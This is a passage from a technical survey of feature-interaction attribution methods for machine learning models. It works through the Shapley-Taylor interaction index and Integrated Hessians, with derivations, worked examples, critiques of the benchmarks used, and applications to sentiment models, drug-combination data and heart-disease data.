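1. Features outside $T$ never change the output, so the dummy axiom gives zero to every set that contains one.
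2. Interaction distribution gives zero to every set inside $T$ that is smaller than both $T$ and $k$.
3. If $T$ has fewer than $k$ members, only $T$ itself is left, and completeness gives it the full 1.
4. If $T$ has $k$ or more members, its subsets of size $k$ are left. There are $\binom tk$ of them. Symmetry makes their scores equal and completeness makes them sum to 1, so each gets $1/\binom tk$.

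The proof also has to show that the index defined by random orderings produces these scores. In any one ordering, the $k$ members of $T$ that arrive last form the only set of size $k$ with a nonzero derivative, because they complete $T$ after the rest of its members have arrived. Every set of $k$ members of $T$ is equally likely to arrive last, so each again gets a score of $1/\binom tk$. Gevaert and Saeys present a proof for the Shapley value that uses the same unanimity functions and gives each member of $T$ a score of $1/t$.

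Put back together, the scores for a general model are

$$I^k_S=a(S)\ \text{ if }|S|<k,\qquad I^k_S=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\binom{|T|}{k}^{-1}a(T)\ \text{ if }|S|=k$$

Sets of fewer than $k$ features get only their own Möbius coefficient. Sets of size $k$ get their own coefficient plus a share of the coefficient of every larger set that contains them. In model B, the pair of features 2 and 3 gets its own coefficient of 1 plus a third of the three-way interaction's coefficient of 3. When $k$ equals the number of features, there are no larger sets, so the index consists of the Möbius coefficients.

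Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, find interaction distribution less natural than Shapley's original axioms. This is a fair criticism, because a user might ask for completeness without having a particular method in mind, whereas interaction distribution nearly specifies the answer for the simplest models. The proof derives the index from a decision about where to assign interactions among large sets of features, but it doesn't justify that decision.

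### The Taylor series in the name

The Shapley-Taylor index has the same structure as a truncated Taylor series plus its remainder. The truncated series approximates a function using its derivatives at one point, and adding the remainder makes the result exact.

Take Owen's multilinear extension $f$ and set all its variables to the same value $t$. The result is the average output when each feature is present with probability $t$, and it goes from $F(\emptyset)$ at $t=0$ to $F(N)$ at $t=1$. Dhamdhere and colleagues expand it around $t=0$:

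$$F(N)-F(\emptyset)=\sum_{0<|S|<k}\Delta_Sf(0,\dots,0)+\sum_{|S|=k}\int_0^1k(1-t)^{k-1}\,\Delta_Sf(t,\dots,t)\,dt$$

Here $\Delta_Sf$ is the derivative of $f$ taken once with respect to each member of $S$. Repeated derivatives with respect to the same feature are zero because $f$ is linear in each variable. Each term in the first sum is the score of a set with fewer than $k$ features, and each integral in the remainder is the score of a set with exactly $k$ features.

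For features 2 and 3 in model B, $\Delta_Sf$ is $1+3x_1$, and

$$\int_0^12(1-t)(1+3t)\,dt=2$$

The Shapley interaction index integrates the same function without the factor $2(1-t)$, which gives 2.5. That factor is 2 when every feature is masked and falls to 0 at the actual input, so Shapley-Taylor pair scores depend most on contexts in which few other features are present.

With $n$ features, the contexts of size $m$ have a combined weight of

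$$\frac{2(n-1-m)}{n(n-1)}$$

in an order-2 pair score. Zhang and colleagues arrive at the same weights from another direction, by splitting each pair's interaction according to the size of its context and asking how the pieces add up to the output. For 20 features, the single context with everything else masked has a weight of 0.1. The context with all 18 other features present has a weight of about 0.005. The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same weight, about 0.053.

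### A three-way cross term

Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the two indices on a linear model with one extra term:

$$F=x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$$

At order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature a main effect of 1 and each pair an interaction of $c/3$. These values sum to $3+c$, the output with all three features present.

The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$, the average of 0 without the third feature and $c$ with it. The pairs then sum to $3c/2$, which is more than the model contains. To restore completeness, one can define the main effects as SHAP interaction values do:

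$$1+\frac c3-\frac12\left(\frac c2+\frac c2\right)=1-\frac c6$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues mistakenly print $1-c/3$ here, which would make the scores sum to $3+c/2$ instead of $3+c$. They conclude that the main effects turn negative once $c$ exceeds 3, but the correct threshold is 6.

Their criticism still holds after the correction. At $c=12$, each feature raises the output by 1 on its own and by more when the other two are present, yet its main effect comes out as $-1$. The Shapley-Taylor main effect stays at 1.

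The excess also grows with the size of the interaction. For a product of $n$ features, the Shapley interaction index gives each pair $1/(n-1)$, so the pair scores sum to $n/2$, while the output is 1. With ten features, that is five times the output. A user can't remove the excess by dividing every score by the same number, because a real model contains interactions of many sizes.

### The majority function

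The second example outputs 1 when at least two of three features are present, and 0 otherwise. When the third feature is masked, a pair's discrete derivative is $1-0-0+0=1$, because both members of the pair are needed for an output of 1. When the third feature is present, the derivative is $1-1-1+0=-1$, because either member of the pair is then enough.

The Shapley interaction index weights the two contexts equally and gives every pair a score of 0. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the first context two thirds of the weight, so every pair gets $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$, and the main effects are 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the zeros for pairs misleading, because a majority function depends entirely on features acting together. They also find that for larger majority functions, the sum of the Shapley interaction index's scores over all sets grows without limit in magnitude and switches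 sign as features are added, even though the output being explained stays at 1.

The value of 1/3 is less informative than it looks, however. Symmetry and completeness force it on any model that treats three features alike, outputs 0 with one feature present and outputs 1 with all three. The product $x_1x_2x_3$ is such a model, and it gets exactly the same scores:

| Model | Shapley-Taylor, single | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Shapley interaction index, pair |
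|---|---|---|---|
| Cross term | 1 | $c/3$ | $c/2$ |
| Majority of three | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Product of three | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

So at order 2, the Shapley-Taylor index can't distinguish a model that needs any two of three features from a model that needs all three. The Shapley interaction index can, although its value of zero for the majority function doesn't show that the interaction changes sign.

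At order 3, the two models get different scores. *Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) calculates the scores for the majority function as 1 for each pair and $-2$ for the triple. For the product, each pair gets 0 and the triple gets 1. The score for each pair in the majority function rises from 1/3 to 1 although the model is the same, so scores computed at different orders are not comparable.

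### The original applications

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tried the index on three models. One was a convolutional network that rated the sentiment of movie reviews, with zero vectors as the baseline. They computed the index for a hundred test sentences and picked out word pairs with large scores, which they report as fractions of the total change in output.

The largest score Dhamdhere and colleagues show, 0.778, comes from "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", where the network had detected the negation. In another sentence, "both" strengthened "inspiring", with a score of 0.1. More strangely, "A" and "crisp" at the start of a review scored 0.48, although "A" alone had almost no effect. The researchers think the network treated "crisp" as stronger because it opened the review. They also found a score of $-0.545$ in a sentence that credits the director John Polson, among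 others, with "a terrific effort", and suggest that the network discounts praise in the third person. These explanations are guesses from single sentences, and the researchers didn't test them by changing the wording.

The second model was a random forest that predicted house prices in Boston from 13 features. Each feature's baseline was its average over the training data. Most of the influential pairs were substitutes. For example, when the predicted price was below the average, the main effects were negative and the interaction was positive, as with the repeated adjectives earlier. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute this to correlations between the features.

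The third was QANet, a network that answers questions by marking a passage in a text. Earlier work had checked whether such networks ignored important words in the question. Pair scores could also show which words in the text the network matched with words in the question. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the text.

The house-price model was small enough for the exact formula, since an input with 13 features has only 8,192 masked versions. The two text models were too large for it, so Dhamdhere and colleagues first used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words, then computed interactions among only those words.

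That shortcut can discard words that matter only in combination. Suppose part of a model is $2x_1x_2-2x_1x_3$. Feature 1 has no effect alone, but it has a strong positive interaction with feature 2 and an equally strong negative one with feature 3. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 half of each interaction, and the halves cancel. Feature 1 scores zero and isn't selected, so neither interaction is tested. The large scores in the published examples show that the index found some strong interactions, but it may have missed stronger ones.

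### Pair scores that include larger interactions

Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that scores for sets of size $k$ are "reductive", because they also include every larger interaction. For example, the majority function with five features needs three features for a majority, so no two features have any effect when the others are masked, and every pair's Möbius coefficient is 0. Each pair still gets a score of 0.1 at order 2, but this is not evidence that those two features in particular work together.

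Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that the Shapley value has a more severe version of the same problem, because it puts all interactions into the scores of single features. Raising $k$ moves the problem to larger sets but makes the explanation longer. With 20 features, there are 210 scores at order 2 and 1,350 at order 3.

Computing a pair's own coefficient takes only four model calls, with neither feature present, each one alone, and both together, while all other features are masked. Subtracting this coefficient from the pair's order-2 score gives the net amount that came from larger sets. For features 2 and 3 in model B, the score is 2 and the coefficient is 1, so half the score comes from the three-way interaction. The difference doesn't identify which larger sets contributed, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel.

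Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call these methods top-distributing, because they assign large interactions to the largest sets that get a score. They recommend such methods for finding strong interactions of a particular size. This seems right for a first search, where a high pair score is a reason to look closer.

### Main effects measured on an empty input

The scores below order $k$ have the opposite problem. They take no account of what happens when other features are present.

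Harris and colleagues illustrate this with the cross-term model at $c=-2$. Each feature adds 1 to the output when at most one other feature is present, but subtracts 1 when both others are. The actual input has all three features, so removing any one raises the output from 1 to 2. The main effect is still $+1$, which correctly describes what the feature does alone but would mislead anyone who wanted to know its effect on this input's output.

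The same problem arises when the scores are used as a simplified model, which predicts the output for a masked input by adding up the scores of all the sets that remain. For model B with only features 2 and 3 present, this gives $2+4+2=8$, but the model outputs 7. The prediction is guaranteed to be exact only when fewer than $k$ features are present or when all of them are. *TT-FSI* describes the index as complete but not faithful.

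Tsai and colleagues built an example in which the consequences are severe. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and every pair loses $p$ through friction:

$$v(S)=|S|-p\binom{|S|}{2}\ \text{ for }|S|\ge2,\qquad v(S)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Tsai and colleagues argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. At $p=0.1$, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0 and each pair $+0.1$, which makes friction between two people look like cooperation. The table shows why the sign is positive.

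| Others already present | Discrete derivative of a pair | Shapley-Taylor weight | Shapley interaction weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.182 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.164 | 0.1 |
| 2 to 9 | −0.1 | 0.655 | 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.1 | 0 |

A pair has 512 possible contexts, and the derivative is $-0.1$ in 502 of them, but the empty context has enough weight to make the pair's score positive. The result is worse at $p=0.2$. All eleven people together earn 0, so every score at order 2 is 0, even though a team of five would earn 3. Faith-Shap, the alternative that Tsai and colleagues propose, gives each person 0.95 and each pair $-0.191$ at this $p$.

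The failure comes from the 11 one-person teams, out of 2,048 possible teams. If each person working alone earned 1 instead of 0, the index would return exactly 1 per person and $-p$ per pair. The index is therefore very sensitive to what the model does when almost everything is masked.

These outputs are as reliable as any others in a game, but they are probably the least reliable for a neural network, because masked inputs are least like the training data when only one word is visible. Each main effect is calculated from only two such outputs. If the network's outputs for isolated words are erratic, the errors go directly into the main effects, and the pair scores must then shift by the same total amount in the opposite direction to satisfy completeness. The index is more reliable when the baseline is an ordinary input, such as the average house in the Boston data, and the goal is to measure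 what features add to that baseline.

### Features that vary continuously

The index treats each feature as either present or masked, so it can't reflect how a feature enters a formula. At the input $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, it gives the same scores to $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1^{100}x_2x_3$. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggested that an integral of the Hessian could define pairwise interactions for continuous features, much as Integrated Gradients attributes a prediction to single features. They left open whether some version of interaction distribution would make such a method unique, and how it would work on ReLU networks.

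Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proposed one answer in 2023, called Sum of Powers. Like the Shapley-Taylor index, it passes interactions among more than $k$ features only to sets of size $k$, but it divides a product of powers according to the exponents of the features in each set. For $x_1^{100}x_2x_3$ at order 2, each pair that includes feature 1 gets about 49.5% of the output, and the pair of features 2 and 3 gets about 1%. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair a third. Sum of Powers is the only linear method that divides products of powers by this rule and whose scores for a smooth function are the limit of its scores for the function's Taylor approximations. As with the Shapley-Taylor index, this uniqueness depends on accepting the rule for dividing the larger interactions.

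## 2020: Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own output

Dhamdhere and colleagues had suggested that an integral of the Hessian could score pairs of continuous features. Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington released such a method, Integrated Hessians, in February 2020. A revised journal version followed in May 2021.

A feature's Integrated Gradients score is a function of all the input features, just as the model's output is, and for a smooth network it has derivatives. Integrated Hessians therefore applies Integrated Gradients a second time, to the score instead of the model's output, to measure how much each feature contributed to that score. In "not bad", the second step measures how much of the score for "bad" comes from "not".

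### The derivation

Write $h=x-x'$ for the difference between the input and the baseline, and $\partial_i$ for the derivative with respect to feature $i$. The Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=h_i\int_0^1\partial_if(x'+\alpha h)\,d\alpha$$

and the pair score $\Gamma_{ij}(x)$ is what Integrated Gradients gives feature $j$ when $\mathrm{IG}_i$ takes the place of the model.

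That requires the derivative of $\mathrm{IG}_i$ with respect to another feature $x_j$. A small change in $x_j$ moves the point $x'+\alpha h$ by only $\alpha$ times as much, so the chain rule adds a factor of $\alpha$:

$$\partial_j\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=h_i\int_0^1\alpha\,\partial_i\partial_jf(x'+\alpha h)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients averages this derivative along the line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by $h_j$. At a fraction $\beta$ of the way along the line, the difference from the baseline is $\beta h$ instead of $h$. The factor $h_i$ therefore becomes $\beta h_i$, and the inner point becomes $x'+\alpha\beta h$. The result is

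$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=h_ih_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\partial_i\partial_jf(x'+\alpha\beta h)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

If $i=j$, the factor $h_i$ also depends on the feature, so the product rule adds a first-order term:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x)=h_i\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\partial_if(x'+\alpha\beta h)\,d\alpha\,d\beta+h_i^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\partial_i^2f(x'+\alpha\beta h)\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

Both integrals run over points $x'+\alpha\beta h$, which all lie on the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. The second derivative at a fraction $u$ of the way from the baseline to the input gets a weight of $-u\ln u$, after adding up all the combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ whose product is $u$. This weight is largest about 37% of the way from the baseline and falls to zero at both ends, so the Hessian at the input, which Cui and colleagues relied on, gets no weight.

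Janizek and colleagues note that applying Integrated Gradients $k$ times would give scores for sets of $k$ features, but they don't pursue this. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later extended the method to larger sets. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats attribution as an operator, like differentiation, so applying it twice gives Integrated Hessians and applying it three times gives third-order scores.

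### Completeness and symmetry

The scores form a table with one row and one column per feature. Each row sums to the Integrated Gradients score of its feature:

$$\sum_j\Gamma_{ij}(x)=\mathrm{IG}_i(x)$$

This follows from the completeness of Integrated Gradients. The scores for the function $\mathrm{IG}_i$ must sum to its value at the input minus its value at the baseline, and $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is zero at the baseline because $h_i$ is zero there. Summing the rows then shows that the whole table sums to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called interaction completeness.

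Model B from the earlier sections, $x_1+2x_2+4x_3+x_2x_3+3x_1x_2x_3$, gives the following table at the input $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zero, rounded to two decimals.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Feature 2 | 0.33 | 2.58 | 0.58 | 3.5 |
| Feature 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 4.58 | 5.5 |

For example, the second derivative for features 2 and 3 is $1+3x_1$. Inserting $x_1=\alpha\beta$ and integrating gives $\tfrac14+\tfrac39=0.58$.

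The table is symmetric, $\Gamma_{ij}=\Gamma_{ji}$, because the order of differentiation makes no difference when the second derivatives are continuous. Each pair therefore appears twice, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add the two entries to report one score per pair, which would be 1.17 for features 2 and 3. Anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

Self completeness means that if a feature has a score of zero with every other feature, its diagonal entry equals its full Integrated Gradients score. Janizek and colleagues therefore call the diagonal entry a main effect, meaning what remains of a feature's score after subtracting its interactions. In model B, however, the features contribute 1, 2 and 4 alone, and their diagonal entries are higher because they include part of the interactions. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki,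 Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) attributes this leakage to the method varying both features of a pair together.

Integrated Hessians also inherits linearity from Integrated Gradients, so if a model's output is a weighted average of two networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted average of their scores. Because the method uses only the function and its derivatives, two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. Neural Interaction Detection lacks this property because it uses the first layer's weights, which can differ between such networks.

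### XOR

Janizek and colleagues illustrate the method with the XOR function from earlier, which has a simple formula:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$$

The output is 0 at both the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$. Along the straight line between them, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1-2x_2$, which falls from 1 to $-1$ and averages 0. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each feature a score of 0, so its scores don't distinguish this input, where two effects cancel, from the baseline, where nothing has changed.

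Integrated Hessians tells the two inputs apart. At the baseline every entry is zero because $h$ is zero. At $(1,1)$ the mixed second derivative is $-2$ everywhere and the average of $\alpha\beta$ is 1/4, so

$$\Gamma_{12}=\Gamma_{21}=-2\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac12,\qquad \Gamma_{11}=\Gamma_{22}=1-2\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$$

The four entries sum to 0, as completeness requires. They show two positive effects and a negative interaction that cancels them.

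The signs are right, but the sizes are half what masking would give. Either feature alone raises the output by 1, and the discrete derivative of the pair is $-2$. The table gives each feature 1/2 and the pair a total of $-1$, because the main effects include the other half of the interaction.

Janizek and colleagues also trained a network on XOR. At $(1,1)$, Integrated Hessians gave 5.48 for each feature's diagonal entry and $-5.48$ for each of the two off-diagonal entries. The entries in each row cancel because they must sum to the feature's Integrated Gradients score, which is zero here. More importantly, the entries are not zero, although the network's Hessian is zero at all four possible inputs. Integrated Hessians detects the interaction because the line from the baseline to the input crosses a region where the network is curved.

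### Number of points and choice of baseline

A computer replaces the double integral with a sum over a grid of $k\times m$ points:

$$\hat\Gamma_{ij}(x)=h_ih_j\,\frac{1}{km}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{p=1}^{m}\frac{\ell}{k}\frac{p}{m}\;\partial_i\partial_jf\!\left(x'+\frac{\ell}{k}\frac{p}{m}h\right)$$

Completeness requires the exact scores to sum to the change in output, so comparing the computed sum with that change tests whether the grid is fine enough. Janizek and colleagues found that about 50 points were enough to approximately satisfy completeness for most problems, and that fewer than 300 were always enough. Larger models and inputs with more features generally need more points.

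The sum is approximate. It uses the right-hand end of each step, so it overestimates any product. For $x_1x_2$, a grid of 16 by 16 points gives each entry 0.28 instead of 0.25, and the table sums to 1.13 instead of 1. Using the middle of each step would give exactly 0.25 with any number of points.

The scores also depend on the baseline. Where no single baseline is natural, Janizek and colleagues draw many baselines from the training data and average over them, a version they call Expected Hessians:

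$$\Gamma^{\mathrm{EH}}_{ij}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\alpha,\beta}\big[(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\,\alpha\beta\,\partial_i\partial_jf(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x'))\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. Drawing a new baseline for each point averages over baselines without a separate grid for each one. The scores then sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baselines.

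In a test on artificial data with known products of features, both versions that averaged over baselines found the important interactions faster than either version with a single baseline. Averaging over baselines from the training data worked better than averaging over random values from each feature's range. But the single baselines were weak competitors. One set every feature to its minimum, and the other was a random point. The test left out the average input, which would have been the obvious single baseline for data centred on zero.

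### Replacing ReLU with Softplus

Because ReLU networks have no nonzero second derivatives, the formula for $\Gamma_{ij}$ returns zero for every pair. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation called Softplus:

$$\mathrm{Softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

This $\beta$ is a constant that controls the sharpness of the bend and is unrelated to the integration variable. Both versions of the paper print $e^{-\beta z}$, which is a sign error. The minus sign would make the function a mirror image of ReLU, close to zero for positive values and large for negative ones.

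Softplus and ReLU differ most at $z=0$, by $(\ln2)/\beta$, which is about 0.07 for $\beta=10$. Softplus replaces ReLU after training without changing the weights, so the network doesn't need retraining. Networks with other smooth activations don't need this replacement. DistilBERT, for instance, uses GELU, which resembles ReLU but has continuous second derivatives.

Smoothing also reduces the number of points needed. For a network with one layer and $d$ features, Janizek and colleagues derived a bound on this number that grows with $d\beta^2$ for a given error. They also measured the error in completeness on random networks with five and ten layers and found that it shrank faster as points were added when $\beta$ was lower, especially in the deeper network. But the values of $\beta$ that make the calculation easiest also change the network most.

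To justify explaining the smoothed network in place of the original, Janizek and colleagues rely on a proof by Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, that smoothing barely changes a network's outputs and first-order attributions. The proof doesn't settle whether the smoothed network's interactions describe the original, because interactions depend on second derivatives, which the smoothing introduces.

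A single unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, shows what can happen. It behaves like a logical AND, with an output of 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at the other three corners. Applying Integrated Gradients twice works even without smoothing. When $x_1+x_2$ is above 1, the first feature's score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_1(x)=x_1\left(1-\frac{1}{x_1+x_2}\right)$$

This function has an ordinary derivative with respect to $x_2$, and integrating that derivative gives $\Gamma_{12}=(\ln2)/4\approx0.17$. So Integrated Gradients can still be applied to its own output in a ReLU network. Only the formula with second derivatives fails, because its derivation assumes that these derivatives are continuous. The table compares this result with those for two smoothed versions of the unit.

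| Unit | Change in output from baseline to input | Discrete derivative | Integrated Hessians, both orders added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Softplus, $\beta=10$ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Softplus, $\beta=1$ | 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

At $\beta=10$ the interaction score is close to the limit. At $\beta=1$ it is a third as large, because the smoothed unit behaves much less like an AND and responds to either feature alone. The completeness test can't detect this, since the output still rises by exactly 1. A user would have to compare the two networks on inputs with some features masked, or check whether the scores stay the same when $\beta$ increases.

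The product $x_1x_2$ has the same four corner values as the ReLU unit, but its pair score is 0.5 instead of 0.35, because Integrated Hessians depends on how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. The Shapley-Taylor index depends only on the corners. Using the values in between is an advantage if a feature such as age can take them. It's harder to defend for words, since a point halfway between "bad" and a zero vector isn't a word.

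Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) also report that Softplus produced noisy interaction patterns in *H-Sets*, their method for finding interacting pixels in image classifiers, so they switched to a different smooth function. They give no measurements of the noise. They also use the Hessian only at the input, where noise from individual units has less chance to average out than along the whole line used by Integrated Hessians. This is a reason to check the choice of smoothing in large image networks, but it doesn't show that Integrated Hessians has the same problem.

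### Removing known interactions and retraining

To test whether the scores identify the right pairs, Janizek and colleagues adapted a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. The original version removes the features that a method ranks highest and retrains the model. The faster accuracy drops, the better the ranking.

Removing two features does not work as a way to remove their interaction, because it also removes their main effects. In $x_1+x_2+0.1x_3x_4$, the only interacting pair is $x_3$ and $x_4$, but removing $x_1$ and $x_2$ does far more damage. Janizek and colleagues therefore created artificial data and removed interactions from the labels instead of the inputs:

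1. They drew 10 independent features from a normal distribution. Each label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions, with pairs chosen at random from the 45 possible ones.
2. They trained a ReLU network with three layers of 64 units, which explained over 99% of the variation in the labels.
3. Each method ranked the pairs, and they removed the interactions in that order by multiplying the term in the label by random noise.
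4. After each removal they retrained the network five times and measured the error on new data.

They repeated this for five kinds of interaction: $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$, $\cos(x_i+x_j)$, the product, the maximum and the minimum. For all five, the error rose faster with Integrated Hessians than with contextual decomposition, Neural Interaction Detection or the plain Hessian. The journal version adds ArchDetect, the detection step of Archipelago, which also did worse than Integrated Hessians.

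The main text of the 2020 preprint states that Integrated Hessians outperformed all existing methods on all interaction types, but according to the appendix, a sampled estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, did just as well. Janizek and colleagues corrected the main text in the journal version, where they describe their method as better than the heuristic methods and equal to both the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. The abstract still says that it outperforms previous methods. The test supports the conclusion that Integrated Hessians matches the two Shapley indices in accuracy while needing less computation when there are many features.

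The test also doesn't fully isolate interactions. A term such as $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$ includes main effects, since it equals $\tanh(x_i)$ when $x_j$ is zero, and the noise destroys those along with the interaction. This probably has little effect on the ranking, because a larger coefficient increases both. But the test would not detect whether a method confuses main effects with interactions.

### Rank correlation with the true interactions

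The preprint includes a second test that the journal version leaves out. Janizek and colleagues used five independent features and gave each of the ten pairs a positive or negative coefficient, with sizes from 1 to 10. In one dataset the label was a sum of products, starting with $10x_1x_2-9x_1x_3$. In the other it was a sum of pairwise minimums and maximums. They trained a network with two hidden layers on each dataset and measured the correlation between each method's ranking of the pairs and the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

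| Method | Products, whole dataset | Products, single inputs | Min/max, whole dataset | Min/max, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Plain Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | n/a | 0.878 | n/a |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

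The dataset-level scores are averages of the absolute scores over all inputs. Even the plain Hessian gets this easy task perfectly right, but single inputs are harder. The plain Hessian's near-zero correlation on products makes sense because the second derivative of $10x_1x_2$ is 10 at every input, while the term can be positive or negative. Integrated Hessians multiplies by the features' differences from the baseline, so it gets the sign right.

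The more worrying number is 0.313, the correlation for minimums and maximums on single inputs. There are two likely reasons for it.

First, Integrated Hessians itself has trouble with functions like the minimum and maximum. For example, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input $(1,3)$ with a baseline of zero is 1 with both features and 0 with either one alone, so the discrete derivative is 1. All of the function's curvature is on the ridge where $x_1=x_2$, and the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,3)$ leaves the ridge immediately. Integrated Hessians therefore reports a main effect of 1 for feature 1 and no interaction. At $(1,1)$ the line runs along the ridge, where the gradient does not exist. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that Integrated Gradients is undefined at that input for the maximum. A trained network rounds off the ridge, so its interaction scores won't be exactly zero, but they will depend on how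 the network rounds it.

Second, the low correlations may partly come from comparing interaction scores with a quantity that includes main effects. Every term in the label involves only two features, so the exact Shapley interaction index should equal each pair's discrete derivative. With five features, Janizek and colleagues could compute the index exactly, but its correlation with the "true" contribution was only 0.271. Unless the network learned the function badly, the "true" contribution must be something other than the discrete derivative, probably the value of the whole term. The two are equal for products with a baseline of zero, but for $\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ the term is 3 and the discrete derivative is $3-1-3+0=-1$.

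Janizek and colleagues also checked that the scores depend on what the network has learned. They compared a trained network's scores with those from a network with random weights and from one trained on shuffled labels. The rank correlation was 0 in both cases, so the scores don't merely reflect the inputs or the architecture. This is a minimal requirement, but some first-order methods have failed it.

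### What the scores showed about sentences

Janizek and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT on movie reviews and compared it with a small convolutional network. DistilBERT classified 91% of the validation sentences correctly, and the convolutional network 82%. Both networks represent each word as a list of numbers, so the researchers computed scores for the individual numbers and added them up by word. They used a zero vector as the baseline and 256 integration points.

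Janizek and colleagues compare the word interactions in DistilBERT and a convolutional network for "this movie was not bad", which the convolutional network misread. They emphasise that the two networks' interactions differ in sign, but the difference in size is more informative. The colour scale runs to 0.4 in each direction for DistilBERT and only to 0.0015 for the convolutional network, so all ten pairs of words together could move the convolutional network's output by at most 0.03. "Not" and "bad" barely interact in that network, which suggests it largely ignored the negation rather than misunderstanding it.

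They also added the repeated adjectives one at a time. DistilBERT rated "a bad movie" as negative with a confidence of 0.9981. Adding "terrible" raised this to 0.9983, adding "awful" raised it to 0.9984, and adding "horrible" did not change it. The output was saturated, with almost no room to become more negative, so the adjectives interacted positively with each other, though each interacted negatively with "movie".

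A single row of the table can explain a surprising first-order score. In a review that praised a director for getting realistic performances from a "mainly nonprofessional cast", Integrated Gradients gave "nonprofessional" a positive score, although the word is mildly negative. Its row showed a negative main effect that was outweighed by positive interactions with the surrounding words.

Other interactions are harder to explain. "A" and "good" interacted negatively in "this is a good script", and "this" and "english" interacted positively in a complaint about an English film. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the training data may be too small or biased, or that the network uses interactions among more than two words, which pair scores can't capture. They didn't test either explanation. The intuitive examples are weak evidence of faithfulness, since they show only that some scores match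 what a reader would expect.

### Drug combinations and heart disease

The drug example can be checked against outside evidence. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how cancer cells from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, responded to pairs of drugs. The 1,235 features described which of 46 drugs were present, which molecules they targeted and how active various groups of genes were in the cells.

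Integrated Gradients ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax in the pair as the most important feature. The feature's score varied widely between samples, and Integrated Hessians linked part of this variation to the other drug. Venetoclax had a negative interaction with Artemisinin, so the network predicted a weaker response than expected from the two drugs' separate effects. The interaction was more negative in patients whose cells had high activity in a group of cancer-related genes.

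Janizek and colleagues then used measurements of each drug alone to calculate whether the two drugs had helped or hindered each other in each sample. The network had been trained only on combinations and had not been given these measurements. Its interaction scores were higher in samples where the drugs helped each other than in those where they hindered each other (p = 0.00023), so it had apparently learned something about how the drugs combine.

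This is good evidence, but it concerns only one of more than a thousand possible drug pairs. The interaction is also small. The scores for Venetoclax and Artemisinin go down to about $-0.0025$, while the first-order scores for Venetoclax go up to about 0.15, so this pair accounts for very little of the variation it was supposed to explain. One possible reason is that each drug appears in the input both by name and through its targets, which spreads the interaction over several pairs of features.

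On data from 298 heart patients, Expected Hessians found a negative interaction between being female and the number of major blood vessels with calcium deposits. The network predicted less additional risk from the deposits in women than in men. Janizek and colleagues connect this to the known under-recognition of heart disease in women. But the network also rated patients without chest pain as more likely to have heart disease than patients with typical chest pain, which they attribute to possible problems in the data. They warn in the preprint that interaction scores describe causes of the model's output, not necessarily causes in the world. If the diagnoses in the data missed women with heart disease, the resulting pattern would appear as an interaction even if the scores described the model accurately.

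## 2020: Archipelago, which finds interacting groups first and then scores each group as a whole

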